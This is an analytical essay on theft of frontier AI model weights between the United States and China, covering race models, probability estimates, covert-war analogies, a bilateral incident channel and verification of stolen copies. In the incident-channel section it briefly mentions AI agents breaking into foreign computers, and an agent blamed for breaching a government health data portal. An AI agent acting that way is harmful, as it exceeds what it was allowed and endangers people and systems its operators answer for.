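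*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines uncertainty about intentions. In its game, State A may gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI, and only A knows whether it would use that advantage to violate State B's sovereignty. B has to judge A's intentions from its signals. A state that suspects theft has the same problem, but it also has to guess whether its rival has the capability at all. The game takes that capability as given when A's AI is ready.

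*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines whether two self-interested countries might agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, the countries choose once, and the race ends when one of them builds superintelligence. The paper suggests that future work add a variable for each country's uncertainty about how far ahead or behind it is. A suspected theft would change that uncertainty.

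## Whether open theft would be less destabilizing

In the race models, knowing a rival's strength can make states either more careful or less, so those models don't settle whether open theft would be calmer than suspected theft. The argument that it would be has four steps:

1. A state that can't tell whether its rival has a stolen model plans for the worst.
2. Open theft removes that uncertainty.
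3. What the state then learns is less alarming than what it feared.
4. The state therefore takes milder precautions, and the rival has less to react to.

People who debate AI security online have made a version of this argument that compares AI models to nuclear weapons. Suppose two countries are equally strong, but each sees a 30 percent chance that the other is well ahead. If falling behind would be terrible, both will spend more, then notice the other's spending and raise their own again. If they could count each other's warheads, they could stop. By analogy, major powers might race less if each could get the other's best model, even by stealing it.

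In the example, the truth reassures both countries because they are equal. But if a 30 percent estimate that the rival is ahead is sound, the rival will be ahead in about three of every ten such situations, and in those cases an accurate count would confirm the fear.

Critics in the same debates have pointed out other weaknesses in the analogy. Stealing a model to inspect it gives the thief the model, whereas counting a rival's warheads adds none to a country's own arsenal. Warheads also do little to help a country build more of them, and a country with several thousand gains almost nothing from another. But an AI model may help its holder build a better one, so two countries that knew they were level might both still feel they had to hurry.

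### Does doubt make states plan for the worst?

The bomber and missile gaps are good evidence that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can lead to worst-case planning. But people who lack evidence of a theft may also assume that there was none. The Washington Times (2024) relays a story from Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI about a laboratory's security official who told a colleague that Chinese theft was no concern because no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared. Jeremie Harris, his co-author on the Gladstone report, found it odd to expect a state to show off what it had stolen.

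This is a secondhand account of one conversation, but it is plausible. Lohn described many American AI developers as relative upstarts with little experience as targets of sophisticated espionage. If such a company tells its government that nothing is wrong, the government may not suspect a theft. Revealing one would then alarm a government that had not been worried.

Doubt also doesn't necessarily change what a government does. In the earlier example, a government that weighed losses by their probability and expected the rival to react would wait if the chance of theft were 11 percent. The first step of the argument applies mainly to governments that already suspect theft and base their plans on a cautious estimate.

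### What open theft would leave unknown

Even if both governments know that China has stolen a particular American model, the Americans still don't know whether China has improved the copy, how many chips are running it, what China is using it for, or whether China has taken other models too.

Confirming one theft removes doubt about whether that model was stolen, but it can reasonably increase suspicion of other thefts. Suppose a government thinks its laboratories' defenses are equally likely to be good or bad, and that a theft attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time against good defenses and 50 percent of the time against bad ones. Before any theft is confirmed, the government should think an attempt on its next model has about a 28 percent chance of success. Once it learns that one attempt has succeeded, it should be 91 percent sure that the defenses are bad. If the defenses stay the same,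 its estimate for the next attempt should then rise to 46 percent.

Openness removes one kind of misunderstanding, because a thief that knows it has been caught can see why the victim is taking precautions. In the earlier example, the United States lost 9 units because of China's reaction. Openness might reduce that loss, but it could also increase it if China expected sanctions to follow.

### Is the truth less alarming than the fear?

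A government that puts the chance of theft at 11 percent thinks there was probably no theft. Learning that a theft did occur is bad news for it, unless it had been planning for something worse than what happened.

Suppose again that China is about six months behind without a theft, and that a theft would put it zero to three months behind, with every value equally likely. The table shows how confirmation changes the estimate, assuming the lag after a confirmed theft is known exactly.

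| What the Americans know | Mean lag (months) | 5th percentile (months) |
|---|---|---|
| An 11 percent chance of theft | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| China has stolen an older model | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| China has stolen the best model | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Confirming a theft reassures the government only if it was planning on the cautious estimate and the stolen model turns out to be an older one. It can then prepare for a lag of 2.5 months instead of 1.3. If it was planning on the mean, confirmation makes the situation look much worse, whether the stolen model is older or newer.

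The result also depends on how strong the suspicion was. At a probability of theft *p*, the mean lag is 6 − 4.5*p* months, which falls below 2.5 once *p* passes about 78 percent. So a government that plans on the mean would be relieved to learn of the older model's theft only if it was already nearly sure of a theft. A government may be that sure late in a long spiral, but probably not when it first suspects a theft.

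Openness about thefts also would not dispel a false suspicion, because an innocent rival has no theft to admit. If the 11 percent estimate is sound, the rival is innocent 89 percent of the time.

### A scenario with numbers

The online debates also produced a scenario that shows how much time could be lost to a known theft. In it, a leading country has an AI that can do about 90 percent of the work of AI research. Using all its compute, the country could train a much better model in four months and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, in another four. The leader knows that its rival has the first AI's weights. The rival has only a fifth of the compute, so each step should take it 20 months.

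Neither side is sure of these times. The leader gives an 80 percent range of 2–8 months for each of its own steps and 5–80 months for each of the rival's. If the weights had been secure, the rival would have needed about 18 months to build a similar AI, or 12 on a cautious estimate.

In the scenario, the leader can count on only 5 months if the rival has the weights, but on 12 + 5 = 17 months if it doesn't. With 17 months, the leader could spend more than half its compute on safety and have time to negotiate with the rival.

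This undercounts the rival's work. Five months is the cautious estimate for one step, and the rival must complete two. If both steps took equally long, the cautious figures would be 10 months with the stolen weights and 22 without. The leader needs 8 months at full speed, or 16 if half its compute goes to safety. On the cautious figures, theft therefore still determines whether the leader has time to put half its compute into safety. On the central estimates, the rival would need 40 months even with the stolen weights, so the leader would have ample time to do this.

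The ranges also give the chance that the rival finishes first:

| Situation | Leader puts all its compute into speed | Leader puts half into safety | Added risk of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights are secure | Under 1% | 4% | 4 points |
| The leader sees an 11% chance of theft | 1% | 6% | 5 points |
| The leader knows of the theft | 9% | 22% | 13 points |

(These figures assume that half the expected time is as likely as double, that each country is equally fast or slow at both steps, and that the two countries' speeds are unrelated. They also fix the 18-month lag.)

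The scenario compares known theft only with secure weights. The middle row adds suspected theft, and the comparison suggests that open theft gives the leader a much stronger reason to neglect safety. If a leader that weighs its chances put the probability of theft at 11 percent, being careful would add little to its risk of losing. If it knew of the theft, the same care would add 13 percentage points. A leader that planned for the worst would face the stronger pressure whether it suspected the theft or knew of it.

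This result depends on several assumptions. The scenario's 18-month lag is nearly three times the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours gives for China. If the cautious estimate of the lag were 3.5 months instead of 12, securing the weights would still help, but it would leave the leader only 13.5 months, too little for the 16-month program.

The compute gap has the opposite effect. If the leader had 16 times the rival's compute, as 80,000 Hours estimates for the United States and China, a cautious rival would need 32 months even with the stolen weights. The leader could spend half its compute on safety and still finish well ahead. The break-even point is an eightfold advantage, at which the rival would need 16 months.

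The calculation also assumes that five times the compute means five times the speed. New methods could make the race less predictable. But if both countries found the same steps hard or easy, the leader's extra compute would make it almost certain to win.

### One theft or many

A single theft may have a very different effect from repeated thefts. *Hot Take*, a short post on whether securing AI laboratories could make things worse, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain a commercial or military advantage by training one, so few would invest. If theft were impossible, the first to build very powerful AI could dominate everyone else, so the reward for racing would be huge. Each improvement in security should therefore make racing more attractive.

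The post also acknowledges that the possibility of theft has not done much to discourage investment so far, which weakens its argument. States can probably steal from the leading laboratories already, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Investment may have continued because a company can earn a lot in the months before a rival uses a stolen copy, and most thieves have too few chips to serve its customers. Investors may also underrate the risk.

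Theft makes racing pointless only if the thief can keep stealing new models, but a victim that learns of a theft will try to prevent another. One reply in the online debates describes a scenario in which a company builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, and China steals it because security is weak. The American government then locks down the laboratory and races toward much more capable models, because China's research has sped up as well. If the laboratory had been secured before the theft, the United States would have had a longer lead and a stronger negotiating position.

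The two countries would be level for a while, but this would do little to calm them, because each would know that the next model could put one of them ahead. If American security stayed too weak to stop a leading intelligence service, repeated theft might keep the countries level, but the United States would have to tolerate the thefts, and few governments would say publicly that they were doing so.

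### Knowing that a rival is level

A state may race even if it learns that its rival is weaker than it feared. Papers by Katzke and Futerman and by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe two games that states might be playing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, model the view they oppose as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is therefore better for each country whatever the other does, and a country that sees the contest this way would race whether it had confirmed a theft, suspected one or ruled it out.

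*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. Swapping the 3 and the 4 in the previous example turns it into a trust dilemma. Restraint is then the better choice as long as the chance that the rival will race is below one in three.

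In a trust dilemma, a theft also matters as evidence of the thief's intentions, so confirming a theft can be more destabilizing than suspecting one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Americans think China is 25 percent likely to race if it has stolen nothing and 40 percent likely if it has stolen a model. If they see an 11 percent chance of theft, they put the overall probability that China will race at about 27 percent, and they hold back. If they confirm the theft, that probability rises to 40 percent and they race.

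Knowing that the other side is close could still prevent an attack by the trailing state. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state racing toward a decisive military advantage risks an attack by its rivals, and that the risk is lower if those rivals believe they can win the race themselves. A rival with a stolen model might therefore feel less need to attack the leader's data centers. The leader, however, has lost its margin and may now consider attacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others, and knowing about the theft would not make such a promise more credible.

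### When governments know and the public does not

So far, "open theft" has meant theft that both governments know about. The public might still not know, and whether it does could greatly affect how the governments respond.

In *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Carson (2018) studied why states intervene secretly in foreign wars and why their enemies sometimes help them keep the secret. In the Korean War, the Soviet Union covertly deployed an estimated 40,000–70,000 people to fly combat missions and operate air defenses. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 to spring 1953. American intelligence soon noticed, but the US government said nothing. According to Lawfare, it kept the secret until a wave of declassification half a century later.

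Carson argues that both governments kept quiet because they wanted to keep the war limited. If the American public had known that Soviet pilots were shooting down American planes, it might have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union. Each government could also see the other hiding the fighting, which suggested that it did not want a larger war. War on the Rocks (2019) notes that in Carson's account most attempts at concealment fail among the states involved, so the secrecy mainly keeps the public from knowing.

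A victim of AI theft could try the same approach. The United States could tell China privately that it knew about a theft, set out the consequences of another, and tighten its security. China could then negotiate without admitting anything publicly. If the theft became public, the US president would be under pressure to punish China, and Chinese leaders would find it harder to make concessions under an American threat.

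The historical evidence for this kind of restraint is fairly good, though it comes from only four wars. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a set of reviews introduced by Goddard (2020), the political scientist John Schuessler says Carson's explanation fits 12 of the 16 interventions in the book. The reviewers also raise objections that are relevant to AI.

Schuessler thinks the great powers could tolerate losing the wars Carson studied, and doubts that they would show the same restraint in a higher-stakes conflict over Taiwan. A stolen model that speeds China up by six months may be like one of those limited wars. The case for quiet restraint is weakest if officials expect the stolen model to decide the whole contest, which would be more like a conflict over Taiwan.

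Jessica Weeks, another reviewer, points out that a democratic leader who keeps such a secret may appear weak or passive. If the secret comes out, voters may also feel that the leader evaded checks and balances. Carson replies that leaders can brief legislators privately, for example about a covert cyber retaliation, to show the more hawkish ones that the government is responding. Such briefings might help a president who responded to a theft quietly, provided the legislators also kept the secret.

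The theft of an AI model may be harder to keep secret than a foreign intervention, because the victim is a private company whose staff may talk to colleagues, investors or journalists. Silence also does a kind of harm that has no close parallel in the wars Carson studies, because other laboratories won't learn that they may have the same weakness. And if the thief faces no visible consequences, it may conclude that stealing the next model is safe.

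Theft that the two governments know about privately is therefore more likely to be calming than theft exposed publicly, provided the victim tells the thief what it knows. Otherwise the two governments can't signal restraint by staying silent in public.

### Would a thief reveal what it has?

A thief could openly admit its theft, but usually has little reason to. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article on secret military capabilities, describes the general tradeoff. Revealing such a capability may help adversaries counter it, but a state gets no political benefit from a capability its adversaries don't know about.

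Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they could duplicate it and if the adversary may be unable to counter it. A stolen model only partly meets these conditions. The victim can't take back the copy, even after the thief reveals it. But the victim can close the route the thief used, and can fix software flaws before the thief uses the model to find them. A thief that hopes to steal the next model, or wants to use this one for hacking, is better off keeping the theft secret.

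A thief might reveal its theft if it no longer needed the route it had used, or if it feared an attack. A lagging state threatened by a much stronger rival might reveal a stolen model to show that it was not far behind. If it expected sanctions for the theft, it would have to weigh them against the political benefit of revealing the model.

A state might also falsely claim to have stolen a model. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses revealing information about a capability so that competitors spend money on countermeasures without fully understanding what they face. A false hint about stolen weights could have the same effect. It might also deter a rival, much as Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons.

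A state that had stolen a model could prove it fairly easily by showing the victim some of the numbers in the weights file. Someone who had only distilled the model could imitate its answers but would not have those numbers. Showing them proves only that the thief has that part of the file, and it may let the victim identify which version leaked and help investigators find out how. A thief therefore has reasons to hint at the theft without offering proof, as a bluffer would.

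An unproven claim to have stolen a model can leave a government nearly as uncertain as before. Suppose the Americans put the chance of theft at 11 percent, and believe that 20 percent of thieves would hint at having the model, compared with 5 percent of innocent states. After a hint, they should raise their estimate to about 33 percent. About two-thirds of such hints would be false, so a hint would strengthen their suspicion without making the theft open.

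### Comparing the five cases

Unsuspected theft, true suspicion, false suspicion, open theft and justified confidence can each be dangerous for a different reason, so no single ranking by danger always holds. The table ranks them under five conditions.

| What would cause the harm | Most dangerous | In between | Least dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions by a government that plans on a cautious figure, when any theft was of an older model | True and false suspicion | Open theft | Unsuspected theft, justified confidence |
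| Precautions by a government that weighs losses by probability and has only a mild suspicion | Open theft | True and false suspicion | Unsuspected theft, justified confidence |
| Public demands for retaliation | Open theft known to the public | True and false suspicion, if they become public | Unsuspected theft, justified confidence |
| A confrontation in which the victim overrates its lead | Unsuspected theft | True suspicion | Open theft, false suspicion, justified confidence |
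| An attack by a rival that fears the leader is about to win | False suspicion | Justified confidence | All three cases with a theft |

The argument for open theft is based on the situation in the first row, which requires cautious planners, a serious suspicion and a theft that turns out to be less bad than they feared. If the thief has taken the best model, open theft is no better than suspicion, even for these planners. The second row requires only a government that weighs the odds and has not yet acted on its suspicion. This situation seems more likely when doubts about a theft first arise, so making the theft open would probably increase the danger at that stage.

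The first three rows group true and false suspicion together because the victim takes the same precautions either way, though the rival's response may differ.

In the fourth row, open theft has a clear advantage over unsuspected theft, because a victim that knows its model has been copied is less likely to start a confrontation it can't win. An accurate estimate of a rival's capabilities is useful even if it is frightening, so governments have a good reason to look for thefts, though not to want them.

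Justified confidence is among the safest cases in every row except the last. There, a leader that is sure of its security and its lead may feel safe, but a rival with no copy may expect to lose everything. False suspicion is even more dangerous, because it can make the leader speed up while the rival remains far behind. The condition in this row matters only if the rival believes that the leader's AI will soon be decisive and that an attack could stop it.

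Whether open or covert theft is more destabilizing can also change over time. An open theft is probably most dangerous in the first weeks, when the victim is deciding how to retaliate and the stolen model is still close to the victim's best. If both governments hold back, the danger should fall as the stolen model goes out of date.

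## Ways to reduce the uncertainty

A government is usually safer if it has good grounds for believing that nobody stole its model than if it suspects or has confirmed a theft. It can strengthen those grounds partly on its own, by guarding the weights better and judging the evidence more carefully. But it needs spies or the rival's consent to learn what the rival is running.

### Security as reassurance

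In the earlier example, the absence of an alarm lowered the estimated chance of theft from 20 percent to 11 percent when alarms catch half of all thefts, and to 2.4 percent when they catch nine in ten. Stronger locks can help as much as better alarms. If the 20 percent came from a rival that tries to steal a model in 40 percent of cases and succeeds half the time, locks that let only one attempt in ten succeed would lower the estimate after no alarm to about 2 percent with the weaker alarms and about 0.4 percent with the better ones.

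To support a claim that nobody stole a model's weights, a company would need to know where every copy had been, who could read it and what data had left the building. This is easier with few copies in few places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data center and monitoring that center closely. Their aim is to let inspectors monitor every use of the model, but this would also make theft easier to rule out.

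The government probably shouldn't rely on the company's word that its logs would record a theft. Outside testers could stage thefts to check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) proposes rules for testing arms-control monitors that would also suit these tests: agreeing beforehand on what kind of attacker to imitate, disclosing who is paying, letting others repeat the test and reporting the uncertainty.

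Tight security slows research because fewer people can work with the model directly. It can also fail against an insider who knows what is monitored. Doubt about thefts from before logging began fades over time, because after a year of good records it concerns only models at least a year old.

### Estimates, rival teams and response plans

A useful estimate of China's AI might read: "If China does not have a copy of our best model, it is probably about six months behind. There is an 11 percent chance that it has a copy, which would put it zero to three months behind." Putting the worst case and its probability in the same sentence makes a hurried official less likely to pass on one without the other.

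The estimate should also state how much of the 11 percent comes from evidence and how much from presumption. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that American agencies' belief in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was good at hiding things, so the agencies did not expect direct evidence. Had the agencies said so, readers could have seen that a failure to find evidence would never change their conclusion.

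These reforms cost little, but a number can look more precise than the evidence behind it. Thefts are too rare to check an analyst's judgment against, so agencies could score analysts on more frequent questions, such as how well the next Chinese model will do on a given test. The scores could warn of poor judgment, but they would not prove that an analyst can judge thefts.

Rival teams of analysts have a mixed record. The State Department was right to dissent on Iraq's nuclear program, while Team B got most of its criticisms wrong. A government could pick one team inclined to suspect theft and another inclined to doubt it, give both the same evidence and ask what would change their minds. If one team puts the probability of theft at 5 percent and the other at 30, knowing why they differ is more useful than averaging their estimates. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because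 both teams would have read the same reports. Each extra team also exposes secret sources to more people, and a minister may adopt whichever estimate suits the policy.

Plans for responding to a theft should not depend on one unconfirmed report. Suppose an informant's report is four times as likely if there was a theft as if there wasn't. One report should raise the estimated probability of theft from 11 percent to about 33 percent, and a second, independent report should raise it to about 66 percent. But if the second informant only heard the story from the first, the estimate should stay at about 33 percent.

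At a 33 percent probability of theft, the preparations in the earlier example are worthwhile even after accounting for the rival's reaction, but sabotage would hit an innocent country two times out of three. A plan could therefore start with defensive steps, require independent confirmation before sanctions, and let emergency measures lapse unless new evidence arrived. Waiting gives a real thief more time, but sanctions cannot bring the file back, so the delay often does little harm unless there is still a chance to interrupt the copying.

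### Telling the rival in private

A government could privately tell its rival about a suspected theft, even without confirming it. An innocent rival would then at least know why the other side was speeding up and closing its laboratories. The rival would probably deny the theft, and the accuser would learn little from the denial.

A private warning may also lead a thief to hide the copy better or look for the source who revealed it. Coe and Vaynman mention a related dilemma, studied by Carson and Allison Carnegie, in which a state that discloses evidence of cheating may lose its ability to detect the next case. The state could share only its suspicion, but that sounds more like a pretext. The warning might do more good if it also specified which precautions would and would not follow.

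### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have discussed an emergency line for AI since 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". Interest revived in spring 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments.

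On September 25, 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, and China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The Greek trade site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count or what each side would have to share.

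Not much became clearer that autumn. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent then said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after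 the talks included this. By late November neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working.

It is also doubtful that the channel covers theft. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to handle accidents and attacks, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or shutting down a hospital. Reporting a suspected theft would mean accusing the other side of espionage. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the leaders did not discuss the recent spying allegations surrounding the chipmaker Nvidia, which China calls groundless.

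The channel could still prevent some false suspicions. Suppose a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company with more skill than any public Chinese model had shown. American analysts might conclude that China was using a stolen model. If Beijing quickly said that a company had lost control of an experimental agent, and sent some of the logs, the analysts would have another explanation to check. This scenario is plausible because VOA mentions that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal.

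The message might be false, or Beijing might not know about the accident in time. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff and would last only if it protected sensitive information.

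### What inspectors could learn about a stolen copy

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements are about compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that a state uses its declared chips as it claims and checking that it has no significant undeclared ones. It describes six sources that could each eventually provide meaningful evidence without the others: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

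The system is designed for uses of thousands of chips over several months, but a stolen copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips to run and none while it sits on a disk.

| What the victim wants to know | What verification could establish |
|---|---|
| Is the rival training a successor on thousands of chips? | Potentially a good deal, since this is what the proposals are for |
| Is it running the stolen model on a large scale? | Possibly, if inspectors can identify the models in declared data centers |
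| Is it running a few copies? | Very little, because the activity is too small |
| Does it hold the file? | Almost nothing without an insider, a spy or a lucky find |

Some checks would still allow a stolen model to run. Scher and Thiergart discuss letting chips exchange data quickly within a small group while restricting traffic to the outside. This would prevent the chips from being used in a large training run, but they could still run a model that answers text requests. Their example is a group of 128 chips, which could hold three copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 if they were H100s.

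Identifying a stolen model in a declared data center would require something to compare it with. If both governments trusted a machine, it could hold the victim's weights, examine the model in use and report only whether they matched. The comparison would have to work even if the thief had retrained the copy slightly. The victim would also have to put its valuable weights on a machine that its rival had helped to approve.

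Whistleblowers could reveal a copy that no sensor would find, but hiding a copy takes few people, so few could report it. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 33 percent. If 500 know, as they might at a secret training site, a report is nearly certain. A state could also choose its 20 people for their loyalty, so 33 percent may be too high.

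### Testing a rival's best model

Two governments could agree to test each other's models under supervision. Scher and Thiergart describe running the models in a protected part of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved and keeps the weights hidden. The testers could also check that the weights match those the developer uses in service, so the government being tested could not substitute a weaker model.

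That check doesn't show that the rival has nothing better. A rival that wanted to look weak could keep its strongest model out of service and submit its second strongest. The check therefore establishes only a minimum for the rival's capability, while a worst-case planner is concerned with the maximum.

Records of chip use could help reveal undeclared models that the rival trained itself. If the records showed a huge training run with no declared model, the testers could ask where the result was. But a stolen model would leave no such run in the thief's records. A thief and an innocent state could both submit a model six months behind. If they were equally likely to do so, the test would not change an 11 percent estimate of theft.

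### When inspection becomes espionage

Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. If the agreement relies only on the watcher's own intelligence, and future payoffs count at nearly full value, it can hold when

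[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices one that hasn't succeeded yet. *S* is the two states' combined gain from the agreement, *G* is what success would be worth to the cheater compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The higher λ is, the higher τ has to be. With invented values of *S* = 10, *G* = 40, *k* = 1 and λ = 0.2, the watcher needs about a 63 percent chance of noticing. If λ rises only to 0.24, the watcher needs an 82 percent chance.

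The model assumes that everyone learns immediately when an arms program succeeds, because the state gains bargaining power by revealing its new strength. A thief may prefer to keep the theft secret. If the watcher learns of a successful theft only by detecting it, with the same probability τ, the left side becomes τ*S* and the requirement in the first example rises from 63 to 70 percent.

A state that opens its sites to inspectors raises the chance of detection but could endanger itself. Coe and Vaynman think this danger is why Iraq obstructed inspections although it had no banned weapons. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had hidden his weapons programs, but he lived in the palaces and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him and had reportedly placed spies among earlier inspectors. Charles Duelfer's explanation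 is that Saddam wanted Iran to fear him, but Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for this explanation and ample evidence against it.

Rivals can negotiate a solution when inspectors can check one thing without seeing the rest. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realized that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower access. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

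Inspectors may be able to steal the AI models they examine. To confirm which model a data center is running, they need some access to its weights, and China would presumably demand the same access in the United States. An agreement to check whether China had stolen one American model could therefore give it a chance to steal another. Even without the weights, inspectors could learn how a laboratory organizes its training and how quickly the country can mobilize its chips.

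Better technology does not always help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the general point that states can use the same improved information to check an agreement or to gain a military advantage. Daley describes a loop in AI in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the remaining doubt gives its rival's hawks grounds to demand more access, and those demands increase the fear. He compares this with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation.

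A neutral inspector could tell each side only whether the other had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that this arrangement fails if either side thinks the inspector is biased or that its rival's spies have infiltrated the inspection team. An inspector with access to both countries' best models would be a very attractive target for spies.

### How ready the technical answers are

| Proposal | What it could show | Readiness |
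|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Where declared chips are, but not what they run | Could start at once, if the host allows it |
| Security features inside chips | What the chips ran, without exposing the model | Needs major progress; current chips may not withstand a state's attacks |
| Network taps or secure processors beside the chips | Whether the work matches what the host declared | Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could take under two years to design and test |
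| Power meters, plus repeating some of the work elsewhere | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' time | Needs solutions to open technical problems and a data center both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Potentially any violation, including a hidden copy | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of work. Baker and colleagues were hopeful about the long run but expected that states could get around the technical checks until research advanced substantially. In August 2026 Daley still considered it conjecture that monitors of large AI projects could separate evidence of compliance from a hostile state's other secrets. He cited a method for limiting what a check reveals, but researchers had demonstrated it on only six narrow tasks.

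Detection can also come too late. Daley notes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model provides information but no warning. Similarly, if investigators confirm a theft months later, the victim can correct its estimate of rival capabilities and look for other losses, but the thief has already been able to use the model.

### Security can leave the rival in the dark

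Better security reassures the victim but may alarm its rival. Between the world wars, the great powers could limit their battleships without inspections because spies and newspapers could easily tell who was building one. If an American laboratory shut out every foreign spy, it would protect its weights but also deprive China of one way to learn how strong American AI was.

Suppose Chinese analysts have good sources and know that the best unreleased American model is four months ahead of the public ones. After a US security crackdown, they know only that the lead is between two and 12 months, with every value equally likely. Their average estimate rises to seven months. A cautious planner who allows for all but the worst 5 percent of cases would prepare for a lead of 11.5 months, nearly three times the true figure. Tighter American security might therefore lead China to speed up its own AI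 development.

Lax security isn't a good way to reassure China, since a spy who can report on a model may also be able to steal it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong export controls and very strong security might preserve the American lead and make an international agreement unnecessary, at least in the short term. These measures would ease American fears of theft but could make China more afraid of what the United States was building.

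The United States could guard its models' weights while revealing more about what the models can do, for example by sharing test results for unreleased models or allowing supervised tests. It would lose some surprise, and a government that expected a decisive lead might refuse because, as Daley points out, warning the other side weakens that advantage. Chinese analysts would also have to believe that the results came from the best American model, and verifying this would be no easier for them than identifying China's best model is for the Americans.
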